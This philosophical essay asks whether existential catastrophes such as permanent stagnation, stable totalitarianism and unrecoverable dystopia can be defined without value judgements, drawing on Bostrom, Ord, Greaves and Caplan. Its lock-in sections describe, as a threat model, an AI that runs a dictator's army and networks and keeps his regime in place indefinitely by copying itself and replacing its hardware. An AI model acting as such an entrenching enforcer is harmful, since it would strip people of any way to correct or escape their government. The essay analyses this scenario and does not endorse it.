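The average view ranks futures by the average welfare of the people in them. If the lives in the two futures are equally good, the stable society loses nothing, however many more people there might have been. Technology could change this by making lives better, and Bostrom expects it would, because disease and poverty spoil so many lives now. Even if a mature civilisation made the average life ten times better, the stable society would still achieve a tenth of the possible average. That would be a serious loss, but a tenth is far larger than 10^-36.

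Someone who puts justice first may see no loss, because the society is fair by stipulation and nobody can guarantee that a civilisation spread over 10^19 stars would be. Cremer and Kemp extend the point to futures without industry. They see no obvious reason why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should find such a future abhorrent.

Continuity is a harder case. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, bases concern for the future on a commitment to humanity as a vast shared project. This project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the arts, and each generation's wish that its grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. A society that remained stable for a billion years would serve all of these rather well. But Adams also includes the potentially endless search for scientific knowledge, and a society that never makes another major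 advance may have abandoned that part. Bostrom infers that Adams's view gives us a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophe, because it would end the project or drastically curtail it. This is true of extinction, but whether it is true of the billion-year society depends on how much of the project is science.

People who accept the total view can also dislike the classification. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, strongly favours that kind of population ethics, but objects that a civilisation living happily on Earth until the Sun dies would count as an existential catastrophe. If everyone came to reject the total view and therefore stayed on Earth, their change of mind would itself count as the catastrophe. Arepo calls this needlessly biasing, since it builds an answer to an ethical dispute into the vocabulary used to discuss it.

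The bias has practical consequences. The online essay *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* describes a future in which humanity is too afraid of advanced AI to build it and lives on for perhaps 100,000 years at roughly today's level of welfare. The essay classes this as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction caused by AI. Someone who would be content with that future would think the cautious policy had worked.

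### Are advanced capabilities useful for everything?

Bostrom can answer that he doesn't need the total view to regret stagnation. He calls never reaching technological maturity a "prima facie enormous loss" because a mature civilisation could use its capabilities to achieve outcomes of great value. It could reach far more matter and energy than we can and use them far more efficiently, whatever its goals. Greater capabilities also give us more options if we are unsure what is worth wanting.

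The argument works for several goals that don't depend on adding up lives. People who care about wild animals may need much better technology to relieve their suffering. People who care only about those already alive may want it too, because Bostrom expects that people whose minds ran on computers, or whose bodies medicine could keep repairing, would have potentially unlimited lifespans. How much life such people could have would then depend on the resources they controlled.

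But this last view also shows how closely the stagnation test fits a particular way of valuing the future. If what matters most is that people now alive get the chance of such a life, it must become available before they die. Bostrom noted in 2002 that, on this assumption, even a smooth arrival at a fully developed posthuman civilisation eighty years later would be a major existential risk, unless medicine could extend lives or preserve the dead in the meantime. The permanent stagnation test allows a delay of millions of years. Both deadlines are descriptive, but choosing between them requires deciding whose lives count and how.

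Bostrom needs to show that failing to reach technological maturity would be a drastic loss, and the usefulness of technology doesn't establish that. A fortune would help almost anybody, so losing one is bad luck. But a parent who only wants to feed and educate three children needs a small part of it, and a monk who has taken a vow of poverty needs none. Similarly, many people's hopes for humanity require some technology, such as vaccines and reliable harvests, but nothing close to the feasible maximum. These people can agree that the billion-year society has lost something useful and deny that the loss is drastic. The loss is drastic only if value keeps growing with resources, as it does on the total view.

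Bostrom acknowledges that more technology can also be dangerous. He worries about a discovery that would give many people immense destructive power with no defence against it. But he doesn't think humanity can safely stay where it is, so he proposes looking for a safe route to maturity. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. It could save fuel by hovering, but it would crash when the fuel ran out, so it should burn more to escape the Earth's gravity.

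This is a good argument against complacency about our present situation. It is weaker against the billion-year society, which sustains itself for a billion years and dies out only when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Arepo argues that most of the value lost in such scenarios comes from this early extinction, and that the quality of life beforehand matters much less. But calling extinction after a billion good years premature again requires a judgement about what the extra time would have been worth.

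### Where the values come in

The stable society is a controversial case of stagnation, but nearly everyone would condemn an unrecovered collapse that began with billions of deaths, or a cycle of such collapses. They would condemn these because of the deaths, which the stagnation test doesn't measure. If civilisation collapsed ten times, with billions of deaths each time, and then reached maturity, it would not have stagnated. Yet a permanent, peaceful plateau on which nobody died early would count as stagnation. So the wide agreement that collapse is terrible can't justify using technological maturity as the dividing line.

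Cremer and Kemp offer a different explanation for the line. They trace it to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three doctrines:

- **Transhumanism** is the view that there is value in exploring ways of being that go beyond the human.
- **Total utilitarianism** is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live.
- **Strong longtermism** is the view that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the far future.

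Cremer and Kemp argue that total utilitarianism and transhumanism are both minority opinions. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians can only be a fraction of those. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men, with a median age in the early thirties. The second survey is weak evidence because it only describes people who joined an association. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and that an unpopular view can still be true. But if the definition rests on these doctrines, it can't be neutral among contested values.

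The technological maturity criterion depends on transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism to different degrees. Bostrom's 2002 wording was transhumanist, since it made posthumanity the milestone. His 2013 version requires the ability to transform human nature but not the decision to do it, so a civilisation of unmodified people could qualify. Strong longtermism is a claim about what we ought to do, and the criterion can be used to classify possible histories without it. Total utilitarianism isn't part of the criterion either, but its account of which outcomes are better, the total view, is by far the easiest way to explain why stagnation is classed with extinction. Cremer and Kemp go too far when they claim that Bostrom equates desirable futures with technological maturity. He treats maturity as necessary for success but not sufficient, since his "flawed realizations" are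 futures that reach maturity and are still dismal.

Bostrom could have picked a lower milestone that was just as descriptive, such as the ability to cure most diseases. That might satisfy someone who mainly wants people to have long and healthy lives, but someone who mainly wants humanity to last would insist on the ability to settle space. A commenter on Torres's example was willing to accept the plateau but not the permanent loss of that ability, because humanity's extinction would then be inevitable. Bostrom's choice makes sense if most of the value that humanity could ever achieve lies in futures that only a civilisation near the limits of technology could create.

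That is a view of the best possible future, though an incomplete one. It requires only that the best future be vastly better than anything a less capable society could achieve, and leaves open whether that future is full of pleasure, knowledge or art. Someone who rejects this view can still use Bostrom's test to identify societies that never reached technological maturity, but has no reason to call all of them catastrophes.

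## Can stable totalitarianism be described without value judgements?

In Bostrom's scheme, a world government that blocks technological progress for ever causes permanent stagnation, whether it is a police state or a democracy. A police state that encourages research and reaches technological maturity doesn't stagnate, so Bostrom can call it an existential catastrophe only if he judges it dismally flawed. Ord would count it as an unrecoverable dystopia, which also involves a value judgement.

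A more direct approach would be to list stable totalitarianism by name as a catastrophe, meaning a worldwide totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely or for an extremely long time. If political scientists can specify what makes a regime totalitarian, and its stability can be calculated from how long it lasts, the definition might need no value words.

### What makes a regime totalitarian

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Totalitarianism*, the Italian theorists who first made the word "totalitarian" popular included Giovanni Gentile, who helped lay the foundations of fascist ideology. He could call a state totalitarian without condemning it, but most later writers meant the word as a condemnation. *Totalitarianism* describes their theories as partly an intellectual tool for defending democracy, and says they all appeal to human life, critical thought and a pluralistic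 society.

The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski published the classic list of criteria for totalitarianism in 1956. The six criteria are an official ideology, a single mass party usually led by one man, police terror, a near-monopoly of mass communication, a near-monopoly of weapons, and central control of the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) quotes almost the same list from the historian Richard Pipes.

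A researcher can check most of these features without an opinion of the regime. She can count the legal parties and find out who owns the newspapers and who sets the price of bread. "Terror" is harder because the word condemns as well as describes, but she could replace it with the number of people the police imprison or kill without trial. A fascist and a liberal with the same records should get the same answers. No state fits the description perfectly, so she also needs a cut-off, but she can choose one without deciding whether a free press is good.

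Juan Linz, another political scientist, distinguished totalitarian from authoritarian rule on similar grounds. An authoritarian ruler such as Franco in Spain tolerates some independent groups, has no elaborate ideology and mostly wants people to stay out of politics, whereas a totalitarian ruler wants to enlist them. This distinction greatly narrows the category of totalitarian regimes. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the research institute V-Dem classes about half the world's countries as autocracies. The guide reserves "totalitarian" for regimes that enforce the whole population's complete subservience to the state.

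*Authoritarianism and Totalitarianism* (Greenfeld, 2026) denies that there are any totalitarian regimes. Greenfeld thinks authoritarianism concerns how institutions organise authority, while totalitarianism is a psychological phenomenon that people express in ideologies. If she is right, the permanent police state needs another name. But this dispute is about how minds and institutions work, and the two sides could still agree about how bad Stalin's government was.

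Caplan's explanation of the features raises a more serious difficulty. He argues that totalitarian rulers needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants. People don't want to change that much, so the rulers had to threaten them and carry out the threats on a massive scale to make them credible.

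A regime that succeeded in remaking people could therefore stop terrorising them, because there would be nobody left to arrest. A researcher using Pipes's list might then conclude that the country was no longer totalitarian. This would not reassure people who fear such a regime. They would want to amend the list, but first they would have to decide whether they had objected to the terror or to the servitude.

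### How long is stable?

Suppose a regime has the same chance, h, of ending each year, whether through war, revolt or reform. Its chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, which falls to one half after about 0.69 / h years when h is small. If h is 1 per cent, half of such regimes end within about 69 years, and only one in 23,000 lasts a thousand. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk must be about 0.07 per cent, and for a million years, about 0.00007 per cent.

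The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were much less durable. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years, the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve, and the Soviet Union's communists held power from 1917 to 1991. North Korea's Kim dynasty had lasted 76 years when 80,000 Hours did its count. The four regimes ruled for a total of 166 years and three fell, which gives an annual risk of collapse of about 1.8 per cent and a typical lifetime of less than forty years. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and this one applies to future regimes only if they are as fragile as past ones.

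In extracts from his chapter posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan questions that assumption, asking whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. He regards succession as the key to how long such regimes last. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

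An invented example shows how much succession could matter. Suppose a regime is in danger only when its leader dies, and each death brings a one in five chance of collapse. With a new leader every 25 years, it faces forty successions in a thousand years, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 7,500. If medicine allowed each leader to rule for 500 years, it would face only two, and its chance would rise to 64 per cent. Dictators have already tried to live longer. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in public money on research that reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink, and Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans.

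Free countries make it harder for a totalitarian state to find new leaders who will preserve the system. A state that isolates itself falls behind its rivals, but if it doesn't, its future leaders learn how people live elsewhere and may lose faith in the system. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals. For this reason, Caplan considers movement towards one the great political danger.

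He also worries about genetics. In a later post on Econlib, he quotes his chapter's suggestion that a regime could test for a predisposition to critical thinking and bar anyone who had it from the party. A more ambitious regime could breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. This might answer the objection that an oppressed population would, over tens of thousands of generations, evolve to resist its rulers, because a state that controlled reproduction could select for obedience much faster than natural selection could favor rebellion.

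Caplan estimates a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He acknowledges that the estimate involves guesswork and explains how it would change under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew at the time | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and people keep their reproductive freedom | 3% |
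| The same technology exists, but governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries makes a 250-fold difference, far more than the genetic technology does. Caplan isn't especially alarmed. He wrote on Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

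Caplan's estimate concerns an event that a historian could identify without a moral theory, but the event is not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. At a constant annual risk of collapse, a regime with an even chance of lasting one millennium has a 1 in 2^1000 chance of lasting a million years. Bostrom treats a delay of several million years as brief, so Caplan's 5 per cent is very little evidence about the probability of a permanent dictatorship.

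80,000 Hours means something closer to permanence, a regime that lasts for many millennia or even for ever. It estimates a 25 per cent chance that technology will make such a regime possible within roughly the next century, a 25 per cent chance that somebody will then try to create one, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent, though the organisation calls the calculation rough and says it is very unsure of all three numbers.

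### Lock-in

A regime can last for millions of years only if something keeps its annual risk of ending almost at zero. Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in, meaning that a feature of society is very likely to stay the same for a very long time.

The main reason to think lock-in might be possible is artificial intelligence. The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he concedes that his main discussion of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy" and was backed only by informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not by an in-depth technical report.

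Riedel later co-wrote a full report, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. The report breaks the problem of keeping institutions stable into preserving information, executing intentions and preventing disruption. It also reviews what has made institutions unstable in the past, such as foreign intervention and the ageing and death of leaders.

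80,000 Hours describes how a dictator might give an AI control of the army, the police and the computer networks, and order it to go on pursuing his goals after his death. The AI would keep many copies of its code, correct any errors and move to new hardware as the old machines wore out. The dictator would not need successors, who might liberalise the regime. The organisation still thinks an attempt would probably fail, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

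Error correction would work equally well for other goals, preserving a bill of rights as faithfully as a manual for the secret police. Finnveden and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether highly stable institutions would be good from their analysis of what makes institutions unstable.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay that challenges Bostrom's exclusive focus on existential catastrophe, proposes ways of improving lock-in. It suggests that decisions made this century might permanently settle the form of a world government, the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. People could delay these decisions, for instance by requiring governments to renew major treaties at intervals, or try to ensure that whatever becomes permanent distributes power widely. The second proposal assumes that some lock-in would not be catastrophic.

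### A permanence nobody knows about

People who live under a regime may be wrong about whether it is permanent. In a case Greaves calls *Secret lock-in*, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and its members reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has already made the dictatorship permanent, and only the dictator's inner circle knows this. Everyone else might go on hoping until the end of human history.

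If the catastrophe is the loss of any chance of recovery, it happened at the takeover, whatever people believed. A definition based on how far our expectations fall can give a different date. Suppose the resistance thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the regime is locked in, and then finds documents proving that it is. The future now looks far worse, so this definition would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe.

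Greaves would prefer to describe the discovery as evidence of a catastrophe. One solution is to judge an event by what it would cause rather than what it would indicate. Finding the documents doesn't lock anything in, so by this test the discovery is not a catastrophe, though the takeover still can be.

The secrecy makes such a regime hard to identify only because people lack evidence. Anyone with access to the inner circle's files could recognise the lock-in without a view on whether dictatorship is bad. So a regime's stability, like its totalitarian features, can be a matter of fact.

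### A permanent liberal constitution

Now suppose the world's governments adopt a single constitution, with free elections, independent courts, freedom of speech and religion, and a ban on slavery. They have it enforced by the kind of AI that kept the dictator's regime in place. The AI stores copies of the text, watches for coups and stops anyone who tries to repeal the constitution, which is as unlikely to end in any given year as the dictatorship was. Few Germans consider it a disaster that their constitution already forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, although only courts and voters protect that constitution.

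A permanent world dictatorship and a world democracy with a permanent constitution would both use force against people who try to overthrow them. Liberals have long defended such force. In 1953 the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued that a democracy could restrict the Communist Party because the party conspired against the ground rules of democracy. Yet lists of existential catastrophes usually include the permanent dictatorship but not the permanent constitution.

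One could reply that the constitution is not totalitarian. It allows many parties and its police don't terrorise anyone, so Pipes's list separates the two regimes. But regimes differ descriptively in countless ways, such as which side of the road people drive on. Anyone who gives this reply still has to explain why this difference decides which permanent regime should be classed with human extinction.

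Another reply is that the constitution locks in much less. People who live under it can change their government, their religion and their way of life, while the dictator's subjects can't. This difference is important, but under the constitution nobody can ever again found a state in which one faith has the force of law. A liberal will think this is a small loss, but a believer who thinks people can only be saved in a godly state will think nearly everything has been lost.

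Liberals might also disagree among themselves. 80,000 Hours suggests that advanced AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and that a state might deny them rights and use them in ways that make them suffer. It calls this a kind of digital totalitarianism. A permanent constitution could protect every human and still treat conscious machines as property. Whether that would be very good or terrible depends on how much the machines matter morally. Someone who cares about farm animals could raise the same problem today.

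*Beyond Existential Risk* counts a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes as an existential catastrophe. But it points out that a society under a permanent dictator could be anything from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. The essay gives good reasons for pessimism. A dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it in case it changed his mind. These are predictions about how dictators would behave, and they count against dictatorship only if we also judge the results to be bad. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would object even to a dictator who made everybody happy.

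The essay also describes a regime that is permanent and more authoritarian than ours but not bad enough to be on the list. In its example, terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would lock in more control over citizens and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

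If the future without a world government would be worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, refusing to form one, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction, has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99. Forming one removes that risk but its permanent controls reduce the future's value to 95, so it is the worse choice by 4. It isn't an existential catastrophe, because 95 per cent of the value survives. It would be one if the same controls destroyed 95 per cent of the value instead of 5. Political scientists could describe the controls in detail without learning how much value they would destroy.

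Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about the end of the world could be used to justify a world government that later turns totalitarian. He may be wrong about how likely this is, but anyone choosing between a risk of extinction and a risk of totalitarianism needs to know how bad each would be as well as how probable.

### Going descriptive

One can always replace "a terrible and permanent government" with "a worldwide regime that has one party and a secret police and will almost certainly never end". Greaves calls this "going descriptive". The new definition is usually narrower and can help people concentrate on the dangers that worry them most. But, like Bostrom's choice of technological maturity as a milestone, it still reflects its author's beliefs about which cases matter.

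Those beliefs can concern facts as well as values. A person who hates tyranny but is sure that every police state collapses within a century will see little use for the category. Someone who expects genetically engineered subjects to be perfectly content, and believes that only happiness matters, will think the definition includes a future with little wrong with it. Both could apply the definition correctly, though they would have drawn the line somewhere else.

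Greaves is also not convinced that descriptive definitions make moral disagreements easier to discuss. Under a descriptive definition, Gentile and a liberal can agree that a permanent totalitarian state would be an existential catastrophe, then argue about whether it would be bad. Under an evaluative definition, they can agree that existential catastrophes are bad, then argue about whether the state would be one. She sees no clear advantage in either approach.

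Her main example of going descriptive is the requirement that an existential catastrophe be permanent. A definition based only on how much value an event destroys does not need this condition, as she shows with a case called *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than we would expect to live after 2200, and all of them are tormented throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, this is as bad as human extinction, but humanity recovers completely.

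Greaves suggests that we may want to exclude such cases because they are unrealistic. The catastrophes that people worry about would reduce welfare throughout the rest of humanity's future. Whether the sadist's case counts as a "permanent" loss depends on the date we measure from. If we keep measuring from the 2020s, the sadist's victims will always count as a huge loss, so in that sense the loss is permanent. To exclude the case, we have to ask at each date whether the future from then on is much worse than it would have been, which it isn't from 2200 onwards.

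The permanence condition rests on a belief about which disasters are likely. When applied to totalitarianism, it can have the effect of making temporary suffering matter less, though it doesn't imply this. If a world police state lasts for a thousand years and a billion good years follow, it takes up about a millionth of that history, which may be a small loss on the total view. But someone who gives priority to preventing suffering, or who cares mostly about the next few centuries, could reasonably think that a thousand years of terror, or about forty generations, belongs on the list of existential risks. Caplan's threshold of a thousand years would suit that person better than Bostrom's requirement of permanence.

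Few people, even among those who doubt that extinction would be very bad, would object to listing a police state that keeps most of humanity in misery for ever as an existential risk. They don't need a view of the best possible future to agree, but they do need to judge that misery is bad, and misery is not among Pipes's criteria or in the formula for how long regimes last. We can describe a permanent totalitarian regime in neutral terms, but we can't justify listing it beside extinction, or leaving the permanent constitution off the list, without deciding which losses matter.

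## What makes an unrecoverable dystopia a dystopia?

A worldwide police state that never ended would be one example of what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. The category also includes societies with no secret police and hardly any unhappy people. To define dystopia descriptively, we would need to find an observable feature that all these societies share.

### Dystopias that nobody, some or most people want

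Ord sorts dystopias into three types by how many of their inhabitants want them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains each type.

An *undesired dystopia* is one that nobody wants. Such a society can last because people who each act sensibly can together produce a result they all hate. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must help to kill anybody who breaks either rule. The system would collapse if enough people disobeyed together, but anyone who disobeyed alone would be killed.

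In an *enforced dystopia*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes one, and the EA Forum suggests North Korea as a real example on a local scale. Such regimes are often totalitarian but needn't be, since a small group that kept everyone else in slavery might not care what the slaves believed.

Most inhabitants of a *desired dystopia* want to live in it. Convergence Analysis quotes three examples from Ord. In the first, people never recognise some important kind of harm or injustice, and so keep inflicting it. In the second, society permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion. In the third, people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that can't feel, without realising what they are giving up.

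A pollster could sort societies into these types without any moral theory, by asking people whether they wanted to keep the society they had. But most people in a flourishing society would presumably also want to keep theirs. So we have to decide that a society is a dystopia before we can use the number of supporters to tell which type it is.

### The rich civilisation with nobody in it

Bostrom's nearest equivalent to an unrecoverable dystopia is flawed realization, his class of technologically mature but dismal futures. He divides it into two types. In an *ephemeral realization*, people use their technology well at first but can't keep doing so. Civilisation might split into factions that can never reunite and that waste their wealth on war, or settlers might use up the resources of space in a race to claim them. In an *unconsummated realization*, humanity never puts its technology to good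 use.

His example of an unconsummated realization is the rich machine civilisation without consciousness, and the EA Forum describes two ways it could come about. People might hand over more and more of their activities to AI agents or digital copies of their minds, and computers might turn out to be incapable of experience. Or computers might be capable of experience, but competition might eliminate the conscious ones, because writing a machine's goals directly into its program could take less computation than motivating it through pleasure and pain. Either way, the economy could keep growing, and the machines might insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living.

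The EA Forum classes this future as a desired dystopia. That label is a little odd. The people who handed over to the machines wanted the change, or at least accepted it, but once the last conscious being has gone, there is probably nobody left to desire or regret it.

Bostrom also describes milder versions. Consciousness might survive in much smaller amounts than a better use of resources would have produced. There might be a vast number of minds that are far less happy than they could have been. Or the minds might be very happy, but with "some other crucial ingredient of a maximally valuable future missing", which he doesn't name. So a flawed realization could contain trillions of happy people and be very unlike an Orwellian dystopia.

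### Four descriptive tests

To identify dystopias without judging them, an observer could ask whether most inhabitants reject their society, whether most suffer severe pain or deprivation, whether the society regularly violates a fixed list of rights, or whether it has no conscious beings. The answers vary a good deal between societies, even if we assume they all last forever.

| Permanent society | Most inhabitants reject it | Most suffer severely | It regularly violates listed rights | It has no conscious beings |
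|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's electric-shock society | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A world police state | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| A contented world with a single religion | No | No | Only if it punishes dissent | No |
| Rich machines without consciousness | No | No | No | Yes |
| A world where everyone lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries | No | No | No | No |

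**Preferences.** An observer could call a society a dystopia if most of its inhabitants don't want it. She wouldn't need her own opinion of the society, but she would still be assuming that people's preferences about their society matter and that the inhabitants are the right people to ask. There is a practical difficulty in a police state, where people would lie about what they want. A worse problem is that a majority can be content at the expense of everyone else. If 60 per cent of people keep the other 40 per cent as slaves and like the arrangement, most inhabitants want it, so the society wouldn't count as a dystopia. The observer could require everyone's consent instead, but then every society would be a dystopia, because somebody always objects.

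**Welfare.** Hunger, untreated disease and early death are measurable, and measuring them would reveal misery that people were too frightened to report. What else to measure depends on what welfare is. Cremer and Kemp mention three kinds of theory, on which well-being consists of pleasant experience, of getting what one wants, or of having certain things that are good for people whether they want them or not. A population that lived on a pleasure drug might do very well on the first theory and badly on the last. A starving person in constant pain is badly off on all three, so a test that covers only such severe deprivation is neutral among contested values, or very nearly.

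The observer would have to set the threshold low, because most people who have ever lived were poor by a modern standard, and few of us think of all human history before the twentieth century as a dystopia. She would also have to decide whose suffering to measure. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that a technologically mature civilisation that left wild animals to suffer could count as a flawed realization, if helping them is an important value. An observer who measured only human suffering could miss this flaw, since every human in that civilisation might be thriving.

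A dystopia could be defined as a society that violates people's rights. If the list of rights prohibited slavery, torture and punishment for beliefs, the slave-owning society would count as a dystopia however many people enjoyed living in it. Bostrom's small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem would not count if the ecosystem collapsed by accident and nobody is mistreating anybody. People also disagree about which rights to list. A liberal would include the right to abandon one's religion, a theocrat would leave it out, and some people would add a right to life for animals or embryos. A short list would have much wider support than a long one, but more societies would pass it.

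**Consciousness.** Treating consciousness as decisive assumes that nothing in a world without experience has value. That is a common view, though some people think knowledge or beauty would be valuable even if nobody was there to enjoy it. According to the EA Forum, the unconscious civilisation may also not be a catastrophe for those whose ethics gives priority to suffering, since it contains none. The absence of consciousness fails as a general test of dystopia, because neither Orwell's police state nor a world whose only conscious inhabitant was a snail would count as one.

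One could combine the tests and call a permanent society a dystopia if most of its members suffer severely, it regularly violates rights on a short list, or nobody in it is conscious. This definition contains no evaluative words if one spells out the list and the threshold for severe suffering. It includes the electric shocks, the police state and the machines, but not the prosperous world or, as long as nobody punishes dissent, the religious one.

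### When the inhabitants approve

Suppose people in the religious world are healthy and cheerful, hardly anyone wants to leave the faith, and nobody punishes those who do. How they feel, what they want and how they treat each other all count in the society's favour. To call it a dystopia, a critic has to appeal to a standard that most of its inhabitants don't share. She might hold that a good life requires questioning one's beliefs, or that a civilisation should not stake its whole future on one answer that could be wrong. Arepo complains that the usual terminology allows for catastrophes that nobody alive would recognise, and this would be one of them.

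The critic may reply that the inhabitants' approval is worthless because their society produced it. People sometimes adapt their preferences to what they can have, and philosophers call such preferences adaptive. A woman who grew up where girls never went to school, for example, may say that she has no wish to read. In other cases somebody creates the preference on purpose. By the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, torturers have taught the hero to love Big Brother. If they did the same to everybody, Orwell's enforced dystopia would become a desired one, but few readers would think it had improved.

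Bostrom says that "neurochemical manipulation" might make a regime impossible to overthrow, and he hopes that humanity can reach technological maturity without corrupting its values and preferences.

Whether the government has put a drug in the water is a question of fact, so a definition could exclude any preference that came from drugs, torture or brain surgery. This deals with the most blatant cases, but outside influences shape everyone's preferences. Parents in the religious world bring their children up to believe, much as liberal parents bring theirs up to be tolerant, and both groups of children will probably be grateful for it. Calling one upbringing indoctrination and the other education requires a view about which influences leave a person free to make up her own mind.

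Disregarding the approval also doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If a drug makes people support their government, they might still have supported it without the drug. The critic could ask what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and had experienced the alternatives. But no poll can measure this, and the experience might change what they want. The woman who learns to read may be delighted only because school gave her the tastes of an educated person.

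Even so, a test of informed preferences is useful because it distinguishes between Ord's examples of desired dystopias. If people replace themselves with machines that they wrongly believe can feel, the result is bad by their own values, so we can call it a dystopia without an outside standard. We need an outside standard if they know that the machines feel nothing and don't mind.

The victims of the unrecognised injustice would presumably object to it, so that world is a desired dystopia only in the sense that most people support it. If the victims are animals, someone has to decide whether their preferences count. In the religious world, most people's preferences depend on a belief about God. An observer can't dismiss that belief as an error without taking sides in the sort of dispute that a descriptive definition is meant to avoid.

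Bostrom argues that there would still be an existential risk even if everyone agreed on which future they wanted and were certain to get it. He imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. People might choose one that seemed the most desirable of all but was dismally flawed. Someone who thinks that the best future is the one people would want after enough thought can partly agree, since the choice might be hasty. But if people had thought for as long as they needed and still chose the same future, that person would have to say that it wasn't flawed.

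### Terrible worlds and disappointing ones

Nobody in the prosperous world is suffering, oppressed or deceived. Yet according to the EA Forum entry, classical utilitarianism may count such a world as a dystopia if it is permanent, because a world designed to produce as much positive experience as possible would be enormously better. This follows from the entry's definition of a dystopia as "a civilization devoid of most value". Ord's word "terrible" suggests a different standard, since a society can lack most of the value it might have had and still be a very good place to live.

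Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, the electric-shock society −50 and the prosperous world 100. We can tell that the electric-shock society is terrible without considering what else humanity might have achieved, because it is worse than nothing. Someone who doesn't believe that a life can be worse than nothing can instead compare the society with ordinary decent lives today. If only experience matters, the machine civilisation is worth 0, so it is a failure if the best possible future is worth more than 0, no matter how much more.

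If the best possible future is worth 150, the prosperous world, worth 100, achieves two thirds of what was possible, and nobody would call it a dystopia. If the best possible future is worth 100,000, the same world achieves only a thousandth and is dismally flawed by Bostrom's standard, though its inhabitants' lives are the same in both cases. So we can judge that a world is terrible without reference to the optimum, but we need at least a rough idea of how good the best future would be to judge that a pleasant world falls disastrously short. We don't need to know what that future would contain.

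Ord accepts that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe for "merely being far short of optimal", and answers with his comparison to parents who don't educate their child. The comparison is persuasive because most children go to school and we know what school does for them, so the uneducated child falls short of an ordinary life, not of the best possible one. Parents who send their daughter to the local school have done nothing catastrophic, even if the world's best tutors would have made her a great mathematician. Ord's example gives us good reason to condemn a future that falls below some familiar, decent standard, but not to condemn the prosperous world, which is well above any standard humanity has reached.

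People who care about the shortfall could describe it differently. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays, separates Surviving from Flourishing, which means improving the future we get if we avoid catastrophe. Someone might put humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent and still expect the future to fall far short of what it could be. For that person, the essays argue, improving the future offers more to gain than making survival more likely. Calculating the gain still depends on how good the future could be. But with these terms, we could say that the people in the prosperous world had survived without flourishing as much as they might have, and keep "dystopia" for horrible places.

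### Can we strip the condemnation from the word?

Even in this narrower sense, calling a society a "dystopia" both describes and condemns it. Philosophers call concepts that do both *thick*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, "bad" is a thin concept because it conveys almost nothing about what an act was like, whereas "selfish" is thick because it usually expresses disapproval and also implies that a person put herself ahead of others. The term "thick" comes from Bernard Williams, who noted in 1985 that whether a thick concept applies depends on how the world is, and that when one does apply, it often gives somebody a reason to act.

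On one view, a thick word is a neutral description with an attitude attached, and we can always separate the two. Simon Blackburn even denies that there are any thick concepts. He thinks there are only loaded words, because the evaluation comes from how people use a word and not from its meaning. If he is right, we could remove the disapproval from "dystopia" and keep the description, just as an atheist can learn which acts a church calls sinful without thinking any worse of them.

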